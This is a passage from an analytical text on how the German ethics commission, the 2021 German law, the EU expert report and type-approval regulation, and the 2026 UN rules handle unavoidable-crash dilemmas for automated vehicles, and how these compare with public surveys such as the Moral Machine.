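The federal transport minister appointed the commission to develop ethical guidelines for automated driving. According to the Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), its fourteen members first met on 30 September 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the commission. The other members included professors of law and philosophy, managers from Daimler and Volkswagen, the president of Germany's largest automobile club, the head of the federation of consumer organisations and a Catholic auxiliary bishop.

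The commission divided its work among five groups. One, led by the criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf, dealt with unavoidable harm. The others covered data, the human-machine interface, ethical questions beyond road traffic, and responsibility for software and infrastructure. The full commission held five meetings in Berlin and test-drove experimental vehicles. In January 2017 it heard outside experts, including the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, who spoke on dilemma situations. The commission's account of its procedure mentions no survey or public consultation.

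The commission's 29-entry bibliography includes the 2016 article by Bonnefon and colleagues on self-sacrificing cars, but none of the 19 footnotes in the discussion chapter cites that article or any other survey of whom a car should spare. Because the entry supports no particular statement, it serves none of the four uses of a survey in a policy text. It indicates only that someone on the commission knew of the article.

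The commission took its examples from other sources. In one, a car on a hillside road encounters children playing, and a human driver could either drive off the cliff or risk killing them. The accompanying note cites the philosopher Patrick Lin. The commission cited a 1951 article by the criminal lawyer Hans Welzel for its definition of a dilemma situation. In Welzel's case, a railway official diverts a runaway freight car away from a full passenger train and kills three workers.

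Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, criticizes the choice of Welzel because Welzel asked whether a court should punish the official afterwards, whereas a legislator has to decide in advance what every car will do. A court can excuse someone who acted in a terrible situation without recommending the act to others. This is a fair objection to the definition but not to the commission's reasoning as a whole, because the commission drew the same distinction in its eighth rule.

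### Rules 7, 8 and 9

The commission issued twenty rules, three of which deal directly with unavoidable crashes. Rule 7 gives top priority to protecting human life, so a car must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. The commission had doubts about making even this a general rule, because property damage can end up hurting people, as when a road tanker spills oil or a city loses power. It adopted the rule anyway because software can follow it and it should reduce harm in most cases.

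Rule 8 concerns choices between one human life and another. According to the commission, such choices depend on the actual situation, so nobody can standardise them or program them in a way that is "ethically unquestionable". A driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully under German law but is not necessarily culpable. A judge decides culpability afterwards, considering all the circumstances, and the commission doubted that anyone could turn that judgment into an instruction for software.

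Rule 9 has four parts:

- In an unavoidable accident, any distinction based on age, gender, or physical or mental constitution is strictly prohibited.
- Nobody may "offset" victims, which means trading one person's life or health for another's.
- Software that aims in general at fewer injured people "may be justifiable".
- People who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who do not.

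The second and third parts conflict. A car that swerves away from five people and hits one has reduced the number of injuries, but it also seems to have offset one victim against five.

### From a hijacked plane to a car

The commission based its answer on Article 1(1) of the Basic Law, the German constitution, which declares human dignity inviolable. In February 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court applied this article to the Aviation Security Act, which had allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane. In the commission's summary of the judgment, the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because doing so would degrade those sacrificed to mere instruments. The commission acknowledged that lawyers and philosophers dispute this position, but held that lawmakers should observe it.

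The commission then argued that programming a car is a different case. The state would knowingly kill particular people on the plane, whereas nobody knows who will be in a crash when a programmer writes the software. Programming that keeps the number of victims low could therefore be compatible with Article 1(1), provided that it reduces the risk to every road user equally, because it is then in everyone's interest beforehand, including that of people who later die. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which lowers the risk for everyone but may harm a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

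This invented example shows why the word "equally" matters. Suppose a car must hit either five people or one, and that cars without any instruction hit each side half the time. If everyone is equally likely to be in any of the six positions, each person's chance of dying is one half. Instructing all cars to spare the larger group lowers everyone's chance to one sixth, because only the person standing alone dies.

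Now suppose that the five are always minibus passengers, the sixth is always a cyclist, and there are 100 such crashes a year.

| | Minibus passengers killed | Cyclists killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 250 | 50 | 300 |
| Spare the larger group | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The instruction saves 200 lives but doubles the deaths among cyclists, so it was not in cyclists' interest beforehand. Real traffic lies between the two examples, because most people sometimes travel alone and sometimes with others, in proportions that vary from person to person. A ministry would need data on how risk is distributed to know whether the commission's condition holds, and no survey of moral verdicts could supply those data.

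In the next paragraph of its report, the commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It called the individual "sacrosanct" and rejected any duty to die for others. Then it allowed that a different answer might be right if several people are already in immediate danger and all that matters is to save as many as possible. It admitted that it had not reached a consensus on this point and recommended further study. Kirchmair considers the sequence confused, and it does leave programmers without an answer on whether a car may swerve from five people towards one, even though it suggests that reducing the number of victims in general may be acceptable.

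The commission also objected to settling such cases by consensus. It argued that even if a programmer made the correct decision for the driver, in line with society's "basic consensus", someone else would still be deciding whether the driver lived or died. The same objection would apply to a car that followed the average of 40 million survey answers. It is strong for the driver on the hillside, who might have chosen to go over the cliff or not to, but much weaker for the children, who have no say even when the driver decides.

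Elsewhere the commission appealed more readily to agreement, writing that the humanist principle of individual dignity "now enjoys universal consensus". It concluded from this that the law should not oblige car users to give up their lives for others. It offered no evidence about what people believe, although its bibliography included a relevant article by Bonnefon and colleagues, whose respondents praised such a sacrifice but gave low support to a law requiring it.

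### What the Act took over

In August 2017 the federal government sent parliament an action plan on the commission's report (Bundesregierung, 2017). In March 2021 it followed with a bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021), which became law that July almost unchanged. The law covers vehicles that drive without a human driver in approved areas. The new section 1e of the Road Traffic Act lists the technical equipment these vehicles need before the Federal Motor Transport Authority will grant an operating permit.

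The list includes an accident-avoidance system, which must meet three conditions. It must be designed to avoid and reduce damage. If it cannot avoid harming one legal interest or another, it must take account of their importance and give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it must not weigh those lives further by personal characteristics.

The English summary by the Library of Congress (2021) gives age, sex, and physical or mental constitution as examples of personal characteristics. These examples come from the bill's explanatory notes, which repeat the commission's list, and not from the clause itself. Neither the commission nor the notes mention social status. A court could easily treat wealth or occupation as a personal characteristic, but the clause does not name either one.

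The third condition also covers more cases than the surveys do. It uses the German word *Gefährdung*, or endangerment, so it applies when lives are at risk, not only when a death is certain. A manufacturer could not avoid it by arguing that its car had only given a child a slightly better chance of survival than an old man.

In the explanatory notes, the German federal government said that the clause was meant to take account of the commission's main finding on dilemma situations, and that any rule on them had to respect human dignity and the right to life and physical integrity. It also thought a general framework for programmers was more suitable than a list of rulings on individual dilemmas, which would always have gaps. Its explanation of the clause cites no survey for any of the four uses.

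The notes do mention public acceptance a few pages later, when they explain why the operating manual must include the manufacturer's declaration that its vehicle meets the requirements. The government thought this would give users confidence. It treated acceptance as a reason to tell people about the safety rules, not to change the rules to match people's preferences.

The Act omits two parts of rule 9. Kirchmair observes that section 1e contains no general ban on offsetting victims and no duty to save the greater number. He suggests that the legislature may have left them out because the commission was divided. This gives manufacturers considerable freedom. Two cars could obey the clause and still behave differently when three people are on one side of the road and two on the other.

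The commission's fourth point, about people who do not help create the risk, has a partial counterpart in a later regulation, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022). If a car can protect its occupants only by endangering the lives of people outside it, it must not give those people's safety lower priority than the occupants'. Kirchmair calls this the "Mercedes rule" and traces it to a Mercedes representative's announcement that the company's cars would put their owners first. That announcement thus had a more visible effect on the German rules than any survey did.

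The regulation was still in force in May 2026, when parliament amended it. In a research note that year, the Bundestag, the federal parliament, described Germany as an international pioneer in legislation on automated and autonomous driving.

### The rules beside the survey verdicts

| Choice in the Moral Machine | Users' average leaning | Commission, 2017 | Binding law, 2021 and 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
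| Humans or pets | Humans | Humans first | Human life has the highest priority |
| More or fewer people | More | No agreement | No specific rule |
| Young or old | Young | No distinction allowed | No weighing by personal characteristics |
| Women or men | Women, slightly | No distinction allowed | No weighing by personal characteristics |
| Fit or large people | Fit, slightly | No distinction allowed | No weighing by personal characteristics |
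| Higher or lower social status | Higher | Not mentioned | Probably a personal characteristic |
| Lawful or unlawful pedestrians | Lawful | Not mentioned | No specific rule |
| Pedestrians or passengers | Pedestrians, slightly | Protects people who do not create the risk | Must not rank people outside below occupants |
| Staying on course or swerving | Staying, barely | Not mentioned | No specific rule |

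Awad and colleagues note in their 2018 article that the users and the German rules clearly agree only on putting humans before animals, which is probably unsurprising. They also note that rule 9 leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, and think it useful for policymakers to know that such programming would have strong support. Later surveys also found strong support for it. Paulo and colleagues report that when Bigman and Gray allowed respondents to choose equal treatment and worded that answer as bluntly as the others, 81.6% still wanted to save more lives.

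The sharpest conflict is over age. Awad and colleagues say that the ban in rule 9 clashes with their users' strong preference for sparing the young. They infer that a government that gives children no special status will have to explain that decision and deal with the anger when a car sacrifices a child. They do not conclude that Germany should change the rule, and they are even less inclined to let cars favour women, athletes or executives.

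The first task doesn't depend on the survey results, because a government should be able to explain any rule about who may die. The second depends on how many people really object to the rule, and the survey results conflict on that point. Most of Bigman and Gray's respondents chose equal treatment when given that option, while in the smaller study by Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman a majority favoured sparing the child. The German rule on age therefore conflicts with what people choose when they have to pick a victim, but may or may not conflict with what most of them think is right.

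The conflicts over gender and fitness are weaker still, because most people choose to ignore these characteristics when a survey lets them. Bigman and Gray cited rule 9, the United States Constitution and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as evidence of a well-established preference for equal treatment, and took the survey's conflict with these documents as a sign that something was wrong with the survey. But a constitution reflects the views of its drafters and later judges, which the public may not share, so their argument needed the new survey data they went on to collect.

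According to Kirchmair, Bonnefon later explained that the Moral Machine team had included personal characteristics to show how dangerous it is to look only at the public's intuitions. This explanation fits the results on social status well but those on age less well, because the 2018 article named the preference for the young as a possible building block of machine ethics.

A defender of the preference for sparing the young could also try to use the commission's vaccination argument. Nearly everyone lives through both youth and old age, so a rule that spares the young would shift danger from early in life to late in life, and a child born today might benefit. But people who are already old when the rule takes effect would bear the extra danger without having had the earlier protection, so the rule would fail the commission's condition that programming must reduce the risk to every road user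 equally.

### Verdicts from behind a virtual wheel

While the commission was at work, researchers at the University of Osnabrück were testing how people behave when driving, not just when answering questions. Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, gave 105 participants control of a car in virtual reality. A person, an animal or an object appeared in each of the two lanes ahead, and participants had either one or four seconds to decide which to hit.

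The participants' choices fit well with a simple model that assigns each type of obstacle a single value and predicts that a driver will tend to spare the one with the higher value. The choices were less consistent when participants had only a second to decide, and the researchers took this as an argument for letting software make such decisions.

The press release for the study contrasted these results with the commission's newly published rules. It said the commission assumed that nobody can model human moral behaviour, which the experiment seemed to refute. This misreads rule 8. The commission doubted that anyone could program such decisions in a way that is beyond ethical question. A model that predicts what drivers do doesn't resolve that doubt, because predicting behaviour, such as how often drivers speed, doesn't show that the behaviour is right.

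Under the last part of rule 9, an adult on the pavement has a stronger claim to protection than a child who runs into the road, because the child helps to create the risk. The press release also included the question of whether most people share this value. This is an example of using survey-style research to judge an existing rule, but the experiment could not answer the question because both obstacles were always on the road.

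Later Osnabrück experiments included pavements, people of different ages, groups of different sizes and the option of driving to one's own death. Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, reported that participants took age into account, would drive onto a pavement if this saved more lives, and were surprisingly willing to sacrifice themselves. Taking age into account conflicts with the commission's ban on distinctions by age, and driving onto a pavement is hard to reconcile with its protection for people who do not take part in traffic. Bergmann and colleagues offered the results as a starting point for a discussion in which society would weigh them against philosophical considerations.

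Faulhaber and colleagues found that drivers generally spared the greater number, and argued from this for an obligatory ethics setting in all self-driving cars. Such a setting might require self-sacrifice, which the commission had refused to impose as a duty. Drivers' willingness to steer their own virtual car over a cliff does not show that the law may make other people's cars do the same. The participants were also a convenience sample, so their choices are weak evidence about the German public.

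### Is the conflict a reason to ask the public?

In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023), Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues wrote that Moral Machine users' preferences were in "direct conflict" with the German commission's guidelines. They called this a "strong motivation" for eliciting preferences in public policy generally, and argued that policymakers who understand such conflicts can begin to reduce them. Their own study examined how to learn people's preferences about which COVID-19 patients should get scarce hospital beds.

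This describes the conflict too broadly, since the users and the commission agreed about animals and the commission left the question of numbers open. The inference is also incomplete, because a mismatch between a rule and a survey may mean that the rule is bad, the survey asked a poor question, or the public is mistaken. More surveys can test the second explanation, as Bigman and Gray's did, but they cannot decide between the other two. They can still be worth doing, because a government that has to explain an unpopular rule needs to know what people object to.

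Awad and colleagues make the more practical argument in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* that public resistance could slow the adoption of a beneficial technology. Kirchmair likewise holds that the programming of self-driving cars should be acceptable to most people, but rejects the idea that survey results alone could determine it.

### Rights, majorities and acceptance

The German constitution puts some questions beyond majority decision. When the Moral Machine results came out, an expert quoted in the Science Media Center's *Welcher Ethik sollten autonome Autos folgen?* said that German lawmakers would have to follow the hijacked-plane judgment in road traffic too, however disputed it might be in ethics, and that the constitution rules out discriminatory legislation. The Basic Law protects the principle of human dignity even against constitutional amendment. If a survey found that nine in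 ten Germans wanted cars to hit the old, parliament would still have no power to pass such a law, because rights must hold against majority opinion to protect the people who need them.

This reply is strong on personal characteristics but less decisive on the number of lives at stake, although according to Kirchmair most German legal scholars read the dignity clause as a strict prohibition on offsetting lives. Hilgendorf, who led the commission's group on unavoidable harm, had argued in 2015 that saving many people cannot justify killing one, but that there is still a moral and legal duty to keep deaths as low as possible. Kirchmair adds that the hijacked plane is a misleading model, because the state would be killing the plane's passengers deliberately and with near certainty, whereas a car usually compares one probability of harm with another. The commission had made a similar point but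 then backed away from the conclusion.

The argument is also somewhat weaker outside Germany. Kirchmair argues that Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects life, does not forbid programming a car to save the greater number, even at the cost of someone's life. The Austrian lawyer Iris Eisenberger disagrees and thinks that such programming would violate human dignity in Austria as well. Where lawyers disagree about what a right requires, a legislature has a choice to make, and evidence of what the public believes could reasonably inform it. In Germany that choice concerns the number of victims, which parliament did not address and on which survey respondents have been most consistent.

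The argument from acceptance is also weak, because nobody has shown that the German rule reduced acceptance. Survey participants said whom a car should spare, but people can dislike a rule and still ride in a car that follows it. The closest evidence points the other way, since nine in ten participants in Bigman and Gray's third study would rather allow a car that ignored age, gender and status than one that considered them. A car that favoured the young might also put off older buyers and pedestrians, who would have good reason to object.

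If the rule against distinguishing people by age proved unpopular, the government could try explaining it before changing it. The commission's twelfth rule entitles the public to information about new technologies and calls for clear communication of the principles behind their programming. But the commission's report would be of limited help in explaining why a car should ignore the difference between a child and a pensioner, which is the question the surveys raise most sharply. Its discussion chapter contains a long argument about sacrificing one person for several but no separate argument about age.

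## The European Union's expert report, its type-approval rule and the United Nations regulation of 2026

Jean-François Bonnefon co-wrote the 2016 article on self-sacrificing cars and the 2018 Moral Machine article. From June 2019 to June 2020, he chaired a group of fourteen experts who advised the European Commission on the ethics of driverless vehicles. The group's report would therefore be the European policy document most likely to use trolley-style verdicts as evidence of what the public thinks is right.

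*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) is an advisory report that makes 20 recommendations to manufacturers, policymakers and researchers on road safety, data and responsibility. It presents the views of the expert group's members, not the European Commission's. Santoni de Sio, the group's rapporteur, writes in *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles* (2021) that the members included four philosophers, four transport engineers and two lawyers.

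### Two endnotes out of seventy

Two of the report's 70 endnotes cite the surveys. In the introduction, Bonnefon and colleagues define a dilemma situation as a rare accident in which a vehicle cannot avoid a crash but can still choose which road users it will harm, and they cite the 2016 article. They define the term again in recommendation 6, citing the 2016 and 2018 articles.

Both definitions would read the same if respondents had given the opposite answers, because neither includes a percentage, ranking or other result. The group therefore used the surveys only to define a dilemma. The surveys are also absent from two other places where a reader might expect them.

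In recommendation 6, the group mentions "public concerns" that developers might program vehicles to select their collisions by hidden or unacceptable criteria, but it does not support this claim with a survey. The 2016 and 2018 articles would have been poor evidence for it, since the researchers had asked whom a car should spare, not whether people feared secret programming.

The group also discussed the German ethics commission's guidelines and listed the ban on using age and gender among the important principles of earlier bodies. It did not mention that the ban conflicts with the Moral Machine results on age, which the group's chairman had helped to report.

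Two more endnotes could mislead someone searching for survey evidence, because the group did not use either one to report verdicts on whom a car should hit. One cites a 2019 article by Bonnefon and others about trolleys and bull bars in support of fairness between categories of road user. The other cites a 2019 publication by the French agency Cerema on what citizens expect of autonomous mobility as an example of an in-person citizen forum.

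The report did not explain why it gave the surveys so little weight, but another endnote hints at the reason. It agrees with an earlier European task force and a Dutch white paper that moral dilemmas should not dominate the ethics of automated vehicles. Santoni de Sio writes that Patrick Lin, Jason Millar and others began publishing on crash dilemmas in 2014, that mass participation in the online experiment then prompted many more articles, and that critics responded by turning to risk, justice and responsibility. On this account, the surveys influenced policy by helping to make the subject famous rather than by supplying the answer.

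### Agreement found in the treaties

The group still had to say which values engineers should build into a vehicle, although people legitimately disagree about values. According to Santoni de Sio, the group answered that Europe already has an "uncontroversial" starting point in the EU Treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, whose principles society has adopted after critical reflection. The group drew on these documents for principles such as non-maleficence (here, not adding to the risk of harm), dignity, justice and solidarity.

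This amounts to a claim of public moral consensus based on law instead of opinion research. Law has some advantages here, because governments negotiated and ratified the treaties, and the protection they give doesn't change with the wording of a questionnaire. But people who agree that dignity matters can still disagree about what it requires of a car heading for five people, as Kirchmair and Eisenberger do. The group accepted that nobody can apply its principles by a "mechanical top-down procedure". Santoni de Sio also concedes that European values alone may not be enough for a global ethics of transport.

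### Sharing out the danger

The group looked at how risk is distributed instead of at verdicts. For example, a bull bar, the metal frame on the front of some off-road cars, can shift injuries from people inside the car to people outside it over thousands of crashes, even though it doesn't pick a victim in any one of them. Driving software can have a similar effect.

Recommendation 5 asks manufacturers to reduce strong disparities in how much harm different road users suffer relative to their exposure. In the group's example, researchers compare a category's share of deaths with its share of the hours that people spend on the road:

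ratio = share of deaths / share of person-hours.

A ratio of 1 means that a category's share of the harm equals its share of time on the road. In an invented city, cyclists account for 10% of the hours on the road and car occupants for the other 90%. With human drivers, 100 people die each year and 30 of them are cyclists, so the cyclists' ratio is 30/10 = 3. The table compares this with three ways of programming automated cars.

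| | Cyclists killed | Car occupants killed | Total | Cyclists' ratio | Occupants' ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 30 | 70 | 100 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Automated cars, no adjustment | 24 | 36 | 60 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Automated cars that slow down and leave cyclists more room | 12 | 40 | 52 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Automated cars that leave cyclists far more room | 8 | 56 | 64 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Automation without adjustment makes everybody safer, but the cyclists' ratio gets worse because car occupants gain more. With a moderate adjustment, 12 fewer cyclists and four more occupants die than without one. The group would allow this, but extra safety for one category must not raise the total harm to another above its current baseline. For car occupants, that baseline is the 70 deaths under human drivers.

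The largest adjustment also stays within the limit and brings the two ratios close together. Compared with unadjusted cars, however, it saves 16 cyclists while 20 more occupants die. A regulator could therefore follow the recommendation and still choose a policy under which more people die than under the alternatives. Survey respondents might well object, since their most stable preference is for saving more lives. The group did not say how many extra deaths it would accept for greater equality.

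The measure of exposure also affects the result. If cyclists average 15 km/h and cars 45 km/h, cyclists cover 3.6% of the kilometres in this city. Their ratio under human drivers is then 8.4 when exposure is measured by distance, compared with 3 when it is measured by time, which would justify a much larger adjustment.

Bonnefon and colleagues describe such programming as correcting an inequality that partly results from how people drive now, and deny that it puts a greater value on cyclists' safety. Santoni de Sio likewise says that vulnerable people should be treated differently so that they are as safe as everyone else, not safer. The invented figures fit this description, since an hour of cycling remains more dangerous than an hour in a car even after the largest adjustment.

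The group thought the same approach might suit young children, whose movements are hard to predict, and wheelchair users. It also mentioned people with impaired sight, who may not notice a quiet electric car, and pedestrians walking in large groups. In each case, vehicles would have to recognise them reliably, and data would have to show that they suffer unusually high harm for their time on the road. Extra caution around children differs from the Moral Machine users' preference for sparing the young, because a car that slows near a school in case a child runs out is not choosing a child's life over a pensioner's.

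A ministry could do much of this work with crash statistics and traffic counts, but it would still have to decide how much weight to give equality. The group left room for opinion research on that question, suggesting that researchers investigate the "ethical and social acceptability" of such measures and that the public deliberate on them too. Experiments on risk, like those of Krügel and Uhl, address the question more directly than the Moral Machine does. Their German respondents gave cyclists little extra room, so a regulator could not assume that the public would support a large adjustment.

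### Judging the whole drive

Recommendation 6 extends this approach to dilemma situations. The group treats a vehicle's behaviour as acceptable by default under two conditions, rather than listing the right outcome for every possible dilemma. First, the vehicle must have followed the report's main ethical and legal principles, including those on sharing risk, throughout the sequence that led to the crash. Second, no reasonable and practicable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma.

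Suppose an automated car passes a row of parked vans at 40 km/h, where the limit is 50. A child runs out from between two vans, and the car brakes but hits the child. Under recommendation 6, an investigator would ask whether 40 km/h was slow enough beside vans that could hide a child, whether the car had left as much room as it could, and whether it braked at once. If a careful system would have passed at 25 km/h, the car's behaviour fails the test, whoever the victim was. An investigator who thought in terms of the Moral Machine would instead ask whom else the car could have hit.

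Bonnefon and colleagues preferred this test partly because they thought law and ethics may not permit a vehicle to actively decide to hit a specific person. They also thought that the outcome of each option may be very uncertain, and that it is hard to say when ordinary risk management becomes a dilemma. Another reason was that manufacturers may need such a default before they are confident enough to put their vehicles on the road.

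The test also has a practical advantage, because investigators can check a car's speed and distance against its recorded data but can only estimate what would have happened if the car had swerved.

But the test doesn't remove the choice between victims as completely as it seems to. The software has to compare manoeuvres until the moment of impact, and its way of weighing harms affects whom the car hits. Suppose that a braking car has two paths left. On one, it has a 50% chance of hitting a cyclist, who would then have a 40% chance of dying. On the other, it has a 50% chance of hitting an oncoming car with two occupants, each of whom would have a 10% chance of dying. The expected deaths are

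towards the cyclist: 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20

towards the oncoming car: 0.5 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.10.

Software that minimises expected deaths will steer towards the oncoming car rather than the cyclist. Over thousands of crashes, this will shift danger from cyclists to car occupants, although nobody has written a rule requiring it. That may be defensible, because a car's body protects its occupants. But somebody still had to decide that the software should minimise deaths rather than, say, collisions or serious injuries.

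Santoni de Sio reads the principle of dignity as ruling out both implicit and explicit discrimination in how vehicles manage collisions. On that reading, manufacturers would at least have to look for discriminatory patterns.

The group said it was continuing the German commission's work by adding positive recommendations on dilemmas. It did not settle whether a car may swerve from several people towards one, which had divided the commission. The group's doubts about actively deciding to hit someone count against swerving, but a car that continuously recalculates risk might swerve in this way without anyone being able to identify a decision.

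### What the public would discuss

The group defined public deliberation as any social or political process that engages people outside political and regulatory bodies in discussions or decisions. The Moral Machine would not meet this definition, because its users did not discuss the dilemmas with one another or decide how any car would behave. The group made inclusive deliberation a guiding principle so that people from every part of society could be heard.

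On dilemmas, the expert group asked researchers, policymakers and manufacturers to "reassure the general public" about recommendation 6 and to engage people in deliberation about its implications. These tasks fit together badly, because people asked to discuss a policy's implications while officials reassure them about it have less influence than people who can reject it. The group did not say who should organise the discussion, how to select participants, or what should happen if they preferred another rule. Its recommendation on discrimination in transport services mentioned citizen forums, in person and online, which could also work here.

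The group's consultation was much narrower than the one it recommended. Researchers, policymakers, associations and industry experts received a draft at a single workshop and could propose changes. Associations may have spoken for cyclists or pedestrians, but the group's list of participants does not include ordinary members of the public. The group presented its recommendations as open to further discussion, however, and called for "continual public deliberation" as the technology develops.

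### The type-approval regulation of 2022

Binding law followed in August 2022 with the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets out the requirements an ADS must meet before a fully automated vehicle can receive type-approval. The regulation applies directly in every member state. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, and cars that park themselves in designated facilities.

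Annex II includes three points on whom a vehicle may put at risk in an emergency:

- **Point 2.1.1.1.** If the vehicle cannot avoid putting one human life or another at risk, the ADS must not weigh people by personal characteristics.
- **Point 2.1.1.2.** The protection of people outside the vehicle must not rank below the protection of people inside it.
- **Point 2.1.2.** The strategy for avoiding or mitigating a collision should take account of how vulnerable the road users are.

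The annex also requires an ADS to give the highest priority to protecting human life. This rule and the first two points closely match the German rules of 2021 and 2022, which makes a German origin likely but does not prove it. The third point resembles the expert group's recommendation 5. The regulation's eight recitals, the numbered paragraphs in which EU lawmakers give their reasons, cover matters such as use cases, application forms and safety management. The last one notes that a technical committee on motor vehicles had given its opinion. None names a source for these rules or mentions an ethics commission, expert group or survey, so the regulation contains none of the four uses.

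Point 2.1.1.2 bars manufacturers from ranking pedestrians below passengers but does not require them to put pedestrians first, so a car may treat the two alike. A manufacturer could not get approval for the car that respondents in the 2016 surveys were more willing to buy, which protected its passengers whatever the harm to pedestrians. None of the three points mentions the number of people at risk. Because that number is not a personal characteristic, the ban in point 2.1.1.1 does not stop a manufacturer from programming its cars to spare the larger group.

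The points on personal characteristics and on vulnerability can conflict. Suppose a car must risk hitting either a man of 30 or a man of 80 at the same speed. The older man is more likely to die, so a system that took account of physical frailty would steer towards the younger one, the opposite of what most Moral Machine users wanted. But this would mean weighing the two men by age, which the point on personal characteristics bans. The ban probably prevails, because it uses the word "shall" and the point on vulnerability uses only "should".

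The conflict disappears if "vulnerability" refers to how people travel rather than their bodies. The regulation supports this reading, since its examples of vulnerable road users are pedestrians and cyclists. Wheelchair users remain a hard case because a wheelchair is both a way of travelling and a sign of a physical condition.

The regulation follows the expert group less closely on how to share out risk. An ADS must be free of "unreasonable risk", which the Commission defines as an overall level of risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a comparable manually driven vehicle. Suppose that in the invented city a new system kills 35 cyclists and 25 car occupants a year. Total deaths fall from 100 to 60, so the overall risk is lower, but five more cyclists die than under human drivers. The expert group's first recommendation would rule out this system, because under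 it no category of road user should be at greater risk than with conventional driving. An approval authority might object to the system by citing the regulation's points about outsiders and vulnerability, but these contain no figure to check it against.

The manufacturer sets its own criteria for how much risk may remain, but it must take account of accident data where available, the performance of competent and careful human drivers, and the state of the technology. It must also describe how the system behaves in emergencies and declare that the system is free of unreasonable risk. The standard application form has no separate entry for how the system chooses between people, so an authority that wanted to check compliance with the ban on using personal characteristics would have to look in the general technical description.

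These points come from the August 2022 text. The regulation is still in force but has since changed, so anyone applying for approval should check the current consolidated version, dated 24 March 2026.

### The United Nations texts of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body where governments coordinate vehicle standards, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. It adopted two texts because countries regulate vehicles in different ways. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the texts are UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26.

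The UN Regulation falls under a 1958 agreement on the mutual recognition of approvals. The Global Technical Regulation (GTR) falls under a 1998 agreement whose members, including the United States, each decide how to bring it into their own law. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the drafters developed the two in parallel to keep their technical requirements aligned.

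UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said the rules were expected to enter into force about a month after the vote, but Regulation 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the 1958 agreement six months to object, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do.

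The closest known equivalent to a rule on victims is a general requirement that "when a collision cannot be avoided, the ADS shall aim to mitigate its severity", which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes from the January draft of the global technical regulation. Another requirement is that the system's driving must not cause a collision. Neither specifies whom the vehicle should protect.

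The accounts by Sidley and UN News and the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) mention no ban on weighing personal characteristics and no rule about occupants and outsiders. This suggests that the final texts contain neither, but does not prove it, because a summary can leave out a clause and the drafters made further changes before June.

If they contain none, much depends on what "severity" means. Suppose a car can hit either a parked lorry at 50 km/h or a cyclist at 30 km/h. Hitting the lorry is more severe if severity means the force of the impact, but hitting the cyclist is probably more severe if it means the likely injuries. A third reading, which adds up the injuries of everyone involved, would favour swerving from five people towards one. The definition would then settle a question on which the German commission could not agree.

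The main test is the safety case, a structured argument that the system is free of unreasonable risk. In it, the manufacturer identifies the hazards, explains how it has reduced them, and supports its claims with simulations, track tests and trials on real roads. The manufacturer must also run a safety management system with regular audits, monitor its vehicles after they go on sale, and report safety-relevant events to the authorities. The vehicles must record data that investigators can retrieve. According to UN News, an ADS must drive at least as well as a competent human.

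Officials chose this approach over detailed thresholds. A Japanese representative who co-chaired the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A manufacturer would therefore have to defend its system's behaviour in a dilemma as part of a general argument about risk, and an authority could review that argument after a fatal crash.

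This is close to the expert group's recommendation 6, because it assesses the system's driving as a whole rather than its choice of victim. But the published accounts do not mention the other demand in recommendation 5, that the remaining danger be shared more equally among categories of road user. Unless the final texts include it, a manufacturer could present a good safety case for a system that saved many car occupants and very few cyclists.

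The accounts of the drafting process mention no survey of whom a car should spare. Sidley describes the drafters as mostly government regulators and technical specialists, with industry associations, research organisations and campaign groups contributing papers and advice. In the United States, NHTSA (2026) gave the public 30 days to comment on the draft global technical regulation. It had also asked for public comments on its 2016 policy.

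The drafters did consider one question that the Moral Machine had also raised when, in May 2026, a representative of Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of "other road user". According to GlobalAutoRegs, the experts noted that the draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, and some asked whether a vehicle would then have to respond to insects. They put the proposal off for further study.

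The Moral Machine users' preference for humans over pets does not appear in the record of the discussion. The proposal would not by itself have made a dog equal to a cyclist, but a regulation that used one term for both would need a separate rule putting human life first, as the German and EU rules do.

Governments will have further chances to deal with such questions, as the drafting group expects at least two rounds of amendments. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) describes a companion document that explains the requirements with examples, including those for critical situations. The drafters could use it to say what "severity" means without amending the regulations.

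## National guidance in the United Kingdom, France, South Korea and China

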